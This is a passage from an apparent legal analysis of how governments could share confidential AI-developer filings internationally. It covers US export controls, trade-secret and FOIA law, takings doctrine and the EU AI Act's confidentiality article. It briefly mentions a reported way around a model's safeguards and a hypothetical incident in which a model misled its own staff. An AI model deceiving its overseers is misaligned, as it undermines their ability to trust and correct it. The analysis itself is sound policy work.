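In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls on AI models far more aggressively than before. Its June 12 letter to Anthropic required a license before any foreign person could receive the company's Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown, the requirement applied worldwide and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Fortune reported the directive and the shutdown within hours (Kahn 2026).

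Accounts of the cause differ. Mayer Brown cites reports that an American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards that gave access to their hacking capabilities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* cites claims that Anthropic had shared powerful versions with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. If that claim is right, the government was reacting to the kind of direct sharing with foreigners that would let a developer bypass official channels.

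On June 26, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that BIS had withdrawn the June 12 controls and that exporting either model no longer required a license, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported.

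The legal theory behind them has more lasting importance for foreign testers. The letter treated remote access to a model as an export, even when the user never receives the model's weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had concluded that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Under the letter's theory, a British tester who typed questions into an unreleased American model from London would be receiving an export. While the letter was in force, the British institute would apparently have needed a license to test either model. The exception for cooperating governments may not have helped, because controls based on military end use usually override most exceptions. The letter did not clearly cover written test results, which describe a model without giving access to it.

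Commerce's authority for the letter was doubtful. The letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia but restricted every foreign person, as an essay for the Harvard Law Review pointed out. The essay also suggested that Anthropic could have invoked § 734.7, which takes widely disseminated software outside the export regulations. The letter's other authority was a statute on emerging technologies. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed that statute's interagency and public notice process. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

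An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter before Commerce withdrew it. The withdrawal may make the case moot, which would leave unresolved whether Commerce can issue such a letter again. A foreign institute that plans to rely on remote access to American models has to account for the risk that Commerce could end that access suddenly with a single letter.

### Joint testing by the American and British institutes

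The best precedent for sharing by consent is from 2024, when the American and British AI safety institutes tested two unreleased models together. Their governments had signed a memorandum of understanding that April. In the autumn Anthropic gave both institutes early access to an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI then did the same with its o1 model. The institutes ran separate but complementary tests of hacking ability, biological knowledge and software development, and for Claude they also tested the safeguards. They gave their findings to the developers before release and published joint reports in November and December.

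The arrangement avoided most of the barriers above. Each institute dealt with the developer directly, so the US government did not have to hand over a model that it held in confidence. The governments mainly shared test methods and results, with the companies' agreement. Civilian institutes did the testing, without a classified benchmark like the NSA's, and the Commerce Department had not yet claimed that remote access was an export.

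A registry could also have developers disclose information directly to each government. Larkmoor could send the same notice to several governments at once, so none of them would need permission to share it with the others. But a developer can omit anything it likes and stop at any time. Two companies agreed to these tests for particular models they were about to release anyway, a smaller concession than telling several governments about every large training run months in advance.

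In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, with nine other members including Japan, Kenya and the EU. The network's first joint exercise used Llama 3.1, which Meta had already released for anyone to download. This was a sensible way to compare testing methods, and it meant the members did not need to work out how to share confidential information.

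Both institutes have since changed their names and emphasis. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became CAISI that June. They kept working together for at least some time. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each said that both institutes had tested its products and safeguards for security flaws. That month the United States and Britain also agreed to a closer partnership between the institutes as part of a technology deal, which the United States suspended in December 2025 during a trade dispute.

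That agreement was not legally binding, and memoranda like the one from 2024 normally aren't either. They can make officials willing to cooperate, but they do not authorize a disclosure that a statute forbids. CAISI's newer testing agreements could include a company's consent to share with Britain. The classified benchmark is a harder obstacle. In 2024 a civilian institute that could publish its results handled the American side of frontier testing. The NSA now decides which models are covered. If the most important findings are in the NSA's assessments, the British institute will need the NSA's approval to see them, even when the developer agrees to share.

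## Trade secret law and the limits it puts on governments

Most of Larkmoor's filing would probably never be classified, and much of it could reach the government without a statute like the Defense Production Act. Trade secret law can still cover it, because that law depends far more on what the information is than on how the government obtained it. In the United States, a criminal statute forbids officials to disclose company secrets without legal authority, and the Constitution may require the government to pay for a secret it gives away.

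### Which entries could be trade secrets

Information in a filing can be a trade secret only if its secrecy makes it valuable and its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it. Sharing it with a regulator doesn't end the protection as long as the regulator has agreed to keep it secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that owners lose their rights in a secret when they reveal it to people with no obligation to protect it.

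| Entry in the sample filing | Trade secret? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's name and size | No | Public |
| Start date | Possibly, until release | Rivals could time their own releases around it |
| Planned compute | Probably, until release | It shows how much Larkmoor is betting on the next model |
| Number of chips | Possibly | Valuable, but outsiders may be able to estimate it from power supplies and satellite images |
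| Location of the data center | No | Visible from the road |
| Security measures | Probably not, as written | Common practice; a detailed network plan would be different |
| Test scores | Doubtful | They show what a model can do and not how to build it |
| Safety incident | Probably not | Embarrassing, but of little use to a competitor |

The start date is the hardest entry to judge. For decades, American courts used the definition in the 1939 *Restatement of Torts*, which excluded information about one-off events in a business, such as the date for bringing out a new model. The federal trade secret statute and most state laws have since dropped that exclusion, so a date can now qualify as a trade secret if it is valuable while it stays secret.

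Test data can also qualify as a trade secret, and in *Monsanto* both sides agreed that much of the company's health and safety data did. But a competitor could have used that data to get its own pesticide approved. Nobody could use Larkmoor's result of 7 out of 10 that way, although the test problems and the software that runs them might be worth copying.

*xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) observes that companies can claim secrecy more easily for specific methods than for general descriptions, because general descriptions reveal less. Most of the sample filing is general, so Larkmoor's best claim might be that the whole document is a trade secret. A compilation can qualify even if some of its parts are public, and this one reveals when training will end.

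A company has to prove trade secret claims in detail. xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. The judge accepted that details of datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general and abstract, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI has appealed and filed its opening brief in May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

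Companies have an incentive to claim too many trade secrets when nobody makes them prove the claims. Oregon requires drug makers to report on price increases and lets them mark entries as trade secrets. By May 2020 they had made 4,865 such claims in 1,112 reports, more than four per report, according to *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, a 2025 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The state had never published any of the marked entries. A government that shared AI filings abroad would need a way to test trade secret claims, or companies could block most transfers by marking every page.

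### The Trade Secrets Act

The criminal statute is the Trade Secrets Act, which bans disclosure "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law". The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and removal from office. The Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, binds federal officers and employees and some others, including private-sector employees assigned to a federal agency under a staff exchange program. It doesn't bind state or foreign officials. If CAISI sent Larkmoor's filing to London, the Act would apply to the person who sent it, not to anyone who read it there.

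Despite its name, the Act covers more than trade secrets. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, it also covers information relating to a company's processes, operations, style of work and apparatus, as well as confidential statistical data. The Act could therefore protect Larkmoor's chip count, which concerns its apparatus, and the start date, which concerns its operations, even if a court found that neither was a trade secret. In 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Act covers at least everything in FOIA's exemption for confidential business information.

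It would be hard to argue that a confidential transfer between governments falls outside the Act. The ban extends to anyone who "makes known" the information in any manner, which is broader than section 705(d)'s "published or disclosed." The Justice Department opinion *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* read a confidentiality clause in an export control law more narrowly, concluding that it barred disclosure to the public but not to other federal agencies. But that opinion interpreted a different text and concerned sharing within one government.

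Few officials are likely to face prosecution for an approved transfer. *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived Justice Department manual for prosecutors, states that the government must prove the official knew that agency policy, a regulation or a law forbade the disclosure. An official who followed a written sharing policy could usually deny knowing the disclosure was forbidden. Agencies worry more about civil suits, because a company can ask a court to stop the transfer.

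### What counts as authorization

The leading case on such suits is *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler held government contracts, so it had to report on the makeup of its workforce and its efforts to employ women and minorities. When outsiders requested the reports under FOIA, the Defense Department's logistics agency decided to release them, relying on Labor Department rules that allowed disclosure in the public interest. Chrysler sued to stop the release.

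The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act applies to official decisions as well as to leaks, so an agency head's approval does not make a disclosure lawful. A regulation can authorize disclosure, but only if it has the force of law. Three conditions follow from the opinion:

- The rule must affect people's rights or obligations, and not merely organize the agency's own work.
- Congress must have granted the agency a power that contemplates such a rule.
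- The agency must have followed the required procedure, which normally means publishing a proposal and inviting comments.

The Labor Department's rules met the first condition and failed the other two. The department traced its authority to an executive order against discrimination, but the Court found no link between the disclosure rules and anything Congress had enacted. The Court also rejected the department's reliance on the general statute that lets department heads manage their own records. It refused to read a power to collect information as a power to publish it, a reading that would have deprived the Act of most of its effect.

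Commerce could write a rule allowing CAISI to send filings to foreign testing institutes if a statute contemplated that kind of sharing. The Court said that the grant need not be specific, so a law telling the agency to exchange safety information with allied regulators would probably be enough even if it never mentioned trade secrets. A law that only told the agency to cooperate on technical standards would be a much weaker basis. Commerce has also had less chance of persuading a court to read its powers broadly since 2024, when the Supreme Court stopped requiring judges to defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

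Commerce might try to skip public comment, because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules that involve a foreign affairs function. Courts read that exemption narrowly, and a company would certainly challenge its use. A normal rulemaking would take months longer but would be safer.

*Chrysler* did not address whether the government can share company information under an executive agreement, which the President makes with another government without submitting a treaty to the Senate. It can if a statute authorizes the agreement and contemplates that sharing. An agreement that rests on the President's powers alone probably would not be enough. Courts have allowed some of these agreements to override state law, mostly in settling claims against foreign governments. But the Court in *Chrysler* looked for a grant of authority from Congress and would not accept a presidential order in its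 place. The government could reply that the President has his own powers over foreign affairs, which he did not have over contractors' hiring. That argument is serious, but no court seems to have resolved it for company filings, so an official who relied on it would be taking a risk.

A nonbinding memorandum, like the one from 2024, has even less legal weight. A Senate-approved treaty would count if it took effect in American courts without further legislation, but many don't.

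Past approvals of sharing offer little support for sending filings abroad. In *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information*, the Office of Legal Counsel advised that the regulator of the big federal mortgage companies could give their proprietary data to certain other financial regulators, all of them federal agencies. Whether a foreign regulator could receive such data depends on whether Congress has contemplated it.

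*Chrysler* also held that a company cannot sue under the Act directly, but can ask a court to review the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act. To stop the transfer this way, Larkmoor would have to know about it beforehand. A 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to warn companies before releasing their confidential business information under FOIA. The order doesn't cover a transfer that CAISI makes on its own initiative, so Larkmoor might not find out until after CAISI had sent the filing to London.

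### Whether sharing weakens the exemption from public requests

FOIA's Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information" obtained from a person, which includes a company. *Chrysler* confirmed that an exemption allows an agency to withhold information but doesn't require it to. Even so, Larkmoor will want to know that sharing its filing with Britain won't make the filing easier for an American journalist to obtain.

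For 45 years, courts generally asked whether release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amounts that individual stores received from the food stamp program. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government receives it under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

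The new test helps frontier developers such as Larkmoor, which no longer has to show how a rival would profit from its chip count, only that it keeps the number private. Incident reports are less clearly protected, because the information must also be commercial. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 2023 that information isn't commercial merely because its release would have commercial consequences, so a report that a model misled its own staff might not qualify. Protection is also weaker for a test score that CAISI produced itself, because CAISI arguably did not obtain it from the company.

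A confidential transfer abroad should not change these answers. Larkmoor treats the filing as private whatever the government does with it, and an agreement that binds the British institute to secrecy is consistent with an assurance of privacy. In *Students Against Genocide v. Department of State* (2001), the appeals court in Washington let the government withhold reconnaissance photographs even though the government had shown them to members of the UN Security Council, because showing them had not put them in the public domain. The case concerned other exemptions, but its reasoning fits Exemption 4 too.

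Sharing a filing with a recipient that has no duty of secrecy could weaken the government's case for withholding it under FOIA. A journalist could argue that the government had never really promised privacy, and if the recipient published the filing, nothing confidential would be left to withhold. Transfers to many countries would also make it harder for officials to explain what harm one more disclosure would do. Since 2016, FOIA has let officials withhold a record only if they foresee such harm or another law prohibits the release. The Trade Secrets Act is such a law, so it supports withholding the filing as long as no rule has authorized publication.

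### The constitutional argument

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. A company that objected to foreign sharing could build an argument on *Monsanto* as follows:

1. A trade secret is property if state law treats it as property.
2. What makes it valuable is the right to keep others out, so disclosing the secret destroys the property.
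3. The company reasonably expected secrecy when it filed.
4. The disclosure serves a public use.
5. The government therefore owes the company compensation.

In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted the first two steps and largely left Congress to decide what counts as a public use. Most of the dispute was about what the company could expect, which the Court determined from the law in force when Monsanto filed each set of data.

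Before October 1972, the pesticide statute didn't address the disclosure of safety data. The Court held that Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy in that period, since the industry had long been regulated and the government might well decide that disclosure was in the public interest. The Trade Secrets Act did not create such an expectation, because it punishes only unauthorized disclosure and does not guarantee companies confidentiality. From October 1972 to September 1978, the statute guaranteed protection for data that companies marked as trade secrets. Disclosing that data later could be a taking, even under a new law that allowed it. After September 1978, companies had notice from the statute that the government could disclose safety data, so a company that filed anyway could not claim that disclosure was a taking.

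A successful takings claim leads to compensation and normally does not stop the disclosure. In *Monsanto*, the trial judge blocked the statute's disclosure provisions, but the Supreme Court threw out that order because the company could sue for compensation afterwards. A developer that wants to keep its filing out of a registry would therefore do better to argue that the transfer violates the Trade Secrets Act.

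The claim that disclosure destroys the secret is also weaker for a registry than it was for pesticides. Monsanto's data would have gone to members of the public and informed the approval of its competitors' products. If the British institute keeps Larkmoor's start date to itself, competitors learn nothing new and the secret loses almost no market value. Sokhansanj (2026) similarly argues in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that laws carry less risk of a takings claim when they direct disclosure to regulators and limit its release. The risk grows with the number of recipients and with any doubt about whether they can keep a secret.

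### Filings made before and after a sharing law

Suppose Congress passes a law in 2028 that lets Commerce send AI filings to an international registry. Larkmoor filed its training notice in February 2027, under a written promise that only American officials would see it. Its filing resembles the data Monsanto submitted during the years when the government promised secrecy. The new law could authorize the transfer and so satisfy the Trade Secrets Act, but the government might still owe Larkmoor compensation for whatever value the company lost. By then the training start date would be worth little. The description of the security measures might still be valuable, though a court might not accept that it was a trade secret.

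If there had been no promise in 2027, Larkmoor's claim would be much weaker, though still better than Monsanto's for the years when the statute was silent. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on the pesticide industry's long history of regulation, which frontier AI does not have. Hattingh draws the opposite conclusion from AI's short history, arguing that when an industry's rules are new, it isn't reasonable to assume that no others will follow. Justice O'Connor, dissenting in part, doubted that regulation should decide the question at all. She pointed out that pesticides were no less regulated after 1972, when the majority thought Monsanto could expect secrecy. Her objection is a good one, because a company can expect close supervision without expecting the government to pass on what it learns.

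The government seems to have a strong, though contestable, case for sharing a filing made in 2029, after the law announced foreign sharing. The Ninth Circuit applied this part of *Monsanto* to Oregon's drug-price law, which gives companies notice that the state may publish trade secrets when the public interest requires it. The drug makers argued that permission to sell a legal product isn't a government benefit. They cited *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit given to growers in exchange for part of their crop. The Ninth Circuit thought that selling drugs in a heavily regulated market was closer to selling pesticides.

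That exchange is harder to find in a training notice. Monsanto got permission to sell its product in return for its data. Larkmoor would have to file before it had anything to sell, and would get only permission to run its own computers in Ohio. The Supreme Court has said that the right to build on one's own land is not a government benefit, even if the owner needs a permit. An AI developer could say the same about training a model. The government's best reply is in *Horne* itself, which distinguished rules that make the sale of hazardous substances conditional on disclosing safety information. Larkmoor's test results and incident report fit that description fairly well, its chip count less so. Congress could reduce the problem by tying the notice to something the company wants from the government, such as permission to sell the finished model.

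The Oregon ruling leaves room for later claims because the court rejected only the drug makers' argument that every disclosure under the law would be a taking. One judge agreed on the narrower ground that Oregon had allowed public-interest disclosure of trade secrets for decades. There is no similar tradition of sending AI filings abroad.

The Supreme Court may soon revise the doctrine. PhRMA (2026), the drug makers' trade association, has asked it to hear the case, and SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* lists one of the questions as whether companies in highly regulated industries always lack a reasonable expectation of secrecy. The Court's docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026) shows that xAI filed a brief in March. Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reported that the Court asked the federal government for its views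 in June. A ruling for the drug makers would make it more expensive for governments to share filings, even under a law that gave companies fair warning.

Pesticide law also offers a drafting model. The 1978 amendments opened safety data to the public but forbade the Environmental Protection Agency to give it to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the submitting company's consent. Congress evidently considered foreign competitors a bigger danger than foreign readers in general. An AI statute could likewise allow transfer to a foreign regulator but ban onward transfer to any developer.

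### International and European law

Almost every likely member of a registry has already agreed to protect trade secrets under Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Article 39 defines a secret much as American law does. It requires member states to let companies prevent others from disclosing, acquiring or using their secrets "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". That phrase covers breach of contract and breach of confidence, and it applies most naturally to rivals and former employees. An official who sends a filing to another regulator under a law that permits it is probably not engaged in a commercial practice.

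Article 39 also has a stricter rule for data that companies must give to governments. States must protect that data from unfair commercial use. They must also protect it from disclosure, unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or they take steps to prevent unfair use. But the rule covers only test data for approving drugs and agricultural chemicals that contain new chemical entities, so it doesn't apply to AI filings. A registry's founders could borrow the wording, which lets a government disclose data as long as competitors can't exploit it.

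The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 uses the same definition and leaves governments even more room. Under Article 3, acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret is lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. Article 1 leaves in place rules that let public authorities disclose information businesses have given them. Article 5 protects people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing, if they act to protect the general public interest. This could cover a developer's employee who reported a concealed incident.

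The directive therefore doesn't block a transfer that another law permits, but it doesn't authorize one either. Its preamble says it does not release public authorities from their duties of confidentiality, such as the professional secrecy that binds EU officials. A European official who wanted to send Larkmoor's filing to the US government would need permission from another law, most likely the AI Act.

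European courts also weigh trade secrecy against other interests. Gauci's *Secrecy Without Oversight* highlights *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which a company would not explain its automated credit scoring. The EU's Court of Justice held that when a company claims trade secrecy, an authority or a court must balance the interests case by case. The ruling concerned a person's right to an explanation of a decision about her, so it helps regulators who want to see company secrets more than those who want to send them abroad.

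### Who pays after a leak

Commerce might lawfully send Larkmoor's notice to a foreign agency soon after receiving it in February 2027, and an official there might then give the start date and chip count to a rival developer. Larkmoor's simplest claim would be against the rival. American, British and EU law all allow a company to sue a competitor that obtained a secret knowing that someone had disclosed it unlawfully. The claim does little if the rival is in a country whose courts won't enforce it, or if the official gave the information to a newspaper that published it.

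The US government would probably not have to pay, because its transfer was lawful and the wrong happened later. It can be liable when its own employees reveal a secret unlawfully. In 2005, for example, the appeals court in Washington let a drug maker sue for damages after the Food and Drug Administration posted the company's manufacturing secrets on its own website. A takings claim would also be weak, because courts hold the United States responsible for a foreign government's taking only if American involvement was direct and substantial.

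Suing the foreign state in an American court is harder still. Foreign states are immune there unless a statutory exception applies, and the exceptions are a poor fit for a regulator's leak. The exception for commercial activity fits poorly because supervising AI companies is a government function, and the one for some wrongs committed in the United States fits poorly because the leak would have happened abroad. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit dismissed claims, including trade secret claims, by an American businessman who alleged that Qatar had hacked his computers and passed the contents to journalists. Since immunity covered that alleged theft, it very likely also covers a regulator's careless disclosure.

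Larkmoor would have a better chance in the courts of the country that leaked. Britain has allowed ordinary civil claims against the Crown since 1947, and its courts protect confidential information. The EU's treaties require it to compensate people for damage its institutions cause. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice ordered the European Commission to pay half of an informant's losses after the Commission handed over documents that allowed his former employer to identify him. A company would have to prove who leaked the secret and what it was worth, which is difficult when several governments hold the same document.

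An international body may be immune from suit in every national court. American law gives international organizations designated by the President the same immunity as foreign states, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) that they can be sued over commercial activities. Keeping a registry of training runs is unlikely to count as a commercial activity. The treaty that creates the body may also grant it complete immunity, as the United Nations has, and its staff usually have immunity for their official acts unless the body waives it.

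Larkmoor would also struggle to hold the body's member states liable. When the International Tin Council collapsed in the 1980s with large unpaid debts, Britain's highest court held that the states that had formed it were not liable for them. Only governments can bring disputes under TRIPS, so Larkmoor could not bring one itself. It could ask the United States to complain on its behalf, but the United States sent the filing and may not want to damage the registry over one company's loss.

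## The EU AI Act's confidentiality article and its route to third countries

Article 78(5) of the AI Act expressly permits the European Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries. American officials have no such express permission. The rest of Article 78 prohibits disclosure, and the permission has several conditions. The Commission could probably send Larkmoor's filing to a federal regulator in Washington if the two first agreed on confidentiality. It is less clear whether the Commission could send the filing to a California state office, and an international registry probably falls outside the article's wording.

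### What the AI Office receives

The notice under Article 52 is the EU filing most like a registry entry. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that its model will meet it. In its guidelines, the Commission expects companies to estimate their compute before the main training run begins. Larkmoor's run would pass the threshold on its third day. If Larkmoor plans to release the model in the EU, its notice is due by mid-March 2027 even on the most lenient reading of the deadline. The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so it would reveal the planned compute but perhaps not the start date or the chip count.

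The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can get the chip count another way. Article 53 requires companies to keep technical documentation and supply it on request. The Code of Practice includes a form for this, with fields for training time in both calendar days and chip-days. Larkmoor would enter about 90 days and 9 million chip-days, and dividing the second number by the first gives 100,000 chips.

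Article 55 adds duties to assess risks and report serious incidents. Larkmoor's January incident might not qualify, because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or a disruption of critical infrastructure, and the model harmed nobody. The Commission can still ask about it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Signatories of the code must submit their model reports unredacted unless a national security law requires otherwise, so the Commission may never receive anything that the US government has classified.

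Articles 53 and 55 each make the information obtained under them, including trade secrets, subject to Article 78. Article 52 has no such clause, but one is hardly necessary because Article 78 covers any information the Commission obtains in carrying out its tasks under the Act.

### The text in force

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It left Article 78 alone. In the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments go straight from Article 77 to Article 95. Article 78 has applied since August 2, 2025. (The copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* gives a date one year later, but Article 113 of the Act lists Article 78 among the provisions that took effect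 early.)

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows one amendment that does affect sharing, a new Article 75a. It gives the AI Office powers to investigate certain AI systems, including products that a developer builds on its own model. The Office may use information collected under that article only for the purposes of the AI Act. If it investigated Larkmoor's coding assistant under Article 75a, it would have to explain how sending the information to a foreign government or body served those purposes. The filings that companies make about their models have no equally explicit limit.

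The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the Omnibus was still a bill, noted that the delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over model developers. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that those powers began on August 2, 2026. Until then the AI Office had relied on notices and what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It can now demand information and access to models, impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover and request a recall, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

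Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access may extend to source code, model weights and everything the company's own employees can see. The regulation entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Office's files could soon contain material far more dangerous than a training notice, and Article 78 governs all of it.

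### Who must keep the information secret

Paragraph 1 of Article 78 binds the Commission, national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that certify AI products, and anyone else "involved in the application of this Regulation". This includes outside experts who evaluate models for the Commission, and the implementing regulation separately requires them to commit to secrecy. A foreign regulator that only receives a file isn't applying the Act, so the article does not bind it, which is why paragraph 5 requires a confidentiality arrangement.

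The article protects companies' intellectual property and trade secrets, but also effective enforcement, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information. Larkmoor's consent would therefore address only the company's own interests. If the AI Office were investigating Larkmoor, it might have its own reasons not to share the file abroad.

Article 78 contains no criminal penalty. EU staff who leak information face disciplinary action, and national officials face whatever penalties their own country provides. Individual officials have less to fear from Article 78 than from the American statutes, but it covers more information.

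A foreign testing institute might get limited access without relying on paragraph 5 if the Commission appointed it as an expert. The implementing regulation does not require an expert to be based in the EU, though the Commission's selection criteria might. If the Commission appointed the British AI Security Institute to evaluate Larkmoor's model, the institute would be helping to apply the Act and could see what it needed for the evaluation. It could not pass the results to the British government or a registry, because it would have the same duty of confidentiality as the Commission.

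### The limit on requests, and Gauci's criticism

Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risks and exercise their powers under the Act. They must protect it against cyberattack and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

The first of these rules stops the Commission from collecting information solely to supply a registry. It could ask for Larkmoor's chip count only if it had its own reason under the AI Act, such as checking the reported compute. The deletion rule creates a difficulty for a registry meant to keep a permanent history of training runs. The Commission might have to delete its copy while the registry kept one, and Larkmoor could argue that a recipient with no deletion rule does not offer adequate protection.

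Gauci argues that Article 78 does not distinguish public disclosure from confidential disclosure to regulators. In Gauci's account, the article allows disclosure only where "strictly necessary" and lets companies obstruct regulators simply by claiming secrecy. Gauci's proposed remedies include secure rooms for examining algorithms and a 30-day deadline for companies to justify those claims.

Much of the essay does not match the Act's text, though it seems to have drawn no published reply. The words "strictly necessary" limit what authorities request from companies, not what they may disclose afterwards. Gauci also quotes a clause about not hindering enforcement that does not appear in Article 78. Article 78 does not entitle a company to withhold a trade secret from the AI Office. Documentation under Article 53 is expected to include trade secrets, and a company that refuses a formal demand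 risks a fine.

Gauci is right that Article 78 has no procedure for disputes over secrecy, but the implementing regulation now provides one for cases that may end in a fine. The Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify each confidentiality claim and supply a redacted version, and may treat the information as not confidential if the company fails to comply. An accused company's outside lawyers and experts can see nearly the whole file but may not show the confidential parts to their client. This arrangement resembles the "confidentiality rings" that Gauci recommends from competition cases. The procedure does not cover ordinary filings, and neither Gauci's proposals nor the regulation addresses sharing information abroad.

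### Consultation and warnings

Under paragraph 3, anyone who wants to disclose information that national authorities have exchanged in confidence, with each other or with the Commission, must first consult the authority that supplied it. The provision also mentions AI systems used by police and border agencies, and it isn't clear whether this limits the whole rule or only an added duty to consult the agency using the system. On either reading, the supplying authority can't veto disclosure. The rule would rarely protect Larkmoor, which files directly with the AI Office. If a French authority had forwarded the incident report, the Commission might have to consult that authority before sending the report to the US government, but paragraph 3 would not require it to consult Larkmoor.

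Paragraph 4 preserves the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and spread warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". It is a weak basis for sharing confidential information with other countries without meeting the conditions in paragraph 5. Paragraph 4 only preserves powers that exist elsewhere, and paragraph 5 would be almost pointless if paragraph 4 already covered other countries. *Recital 167*, in the Act's preamble, describes the aim as trust between authorities at EU and national level, which suggests that "cross-border" means between member states. The Commission could still warn another government that a model had a dangerous flaw, as long as the warning left out confidential details.

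### Professional secrecy

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) places a second duty of secrecy on EU officials. Even after they leave office, they may not disclose information "of the kind covered by the obligation of professional secrecy", especially about companies, their business relations or their costs. This duty ranks above the AI Act because the TFEU is one of the EU's two founding treaties.

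The treaty doesn't define the protected information, so the courts have done it. In *Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission* (2006), an Austrian bank tried to stop the Commission from publishing parts of a decision that had fined it for fixing prices. The EU's General Court dismissed the challenge and set out three conditions for protection:

- Only a limited number of people know the information.
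- Its disclosure is liable to cause serious harm to the person who supplied it or to someone else.
- The interests at stake are objectively worthy of protection.

Larkmoor's start date could meet all three conditions before the model's release but fail the second afterwards. The description of its isolated network might meet them for longer. The third condition could leave parts of an incident report unprotected, because the court gave little weight to a company's wish to hide the details of its own wrongdoing. If the incident showed that Larkmoor had broken the AI Act, embarrassment alone would not justify keeping those details confidential.

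*Baumeister* (2018) concerned a German investor who had lost money in a fraudulent investment firm and wanted the financial regulator's file on it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that under the directive on investment firms, information in the file was confidential only if it was not public and its release would probably harm either someone's interests or the system of supervision. The court also presumed that business information at least five years old was no longer secret, unless a party showed that it was still essential to a company's commercial position. Courts might well apply similar reasoning to AI filings. A registry could then publish most entries after five years while withholding details of security or testing methods.

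Both cases concerned release to outsiders with no duty of secrecy. A transfer under paragraph 5 is easier to reconcile with Article 339 because the recipient must keep the information confidential. But the company that supplied the information may have a right to be heard first. In *SEP v Commission* (1994), a Dutch electricity company refused to give the Commission its gas contract with a Norwegian supplier because it feared that the Commission would pass the contract to the Dutch government, which had an interest in a competing gas company. The Court of Justice upheld the Commission's demand, but only because the company had safeguards. Before sending business secrets to the Dutch authorities over the company's objection, the Commission had to hear the company and issue a decision that the company could challenge in court.

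The same principle should apply even more strongly to a foreign government, which has no EU duty of secrecy. Paragraph 5 requires neither notice nor consent, but Larkmoor could cite *SEP* to argue for notice, especially if the recipient had a stake in one of its rivals.

### Public access to EU documents

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents the Commission holds. The Commission must refuse access if release would undermine public security or international relations. It must also refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Because refusal is mandatory in these cases, the rules are stronger than the American exemptions.

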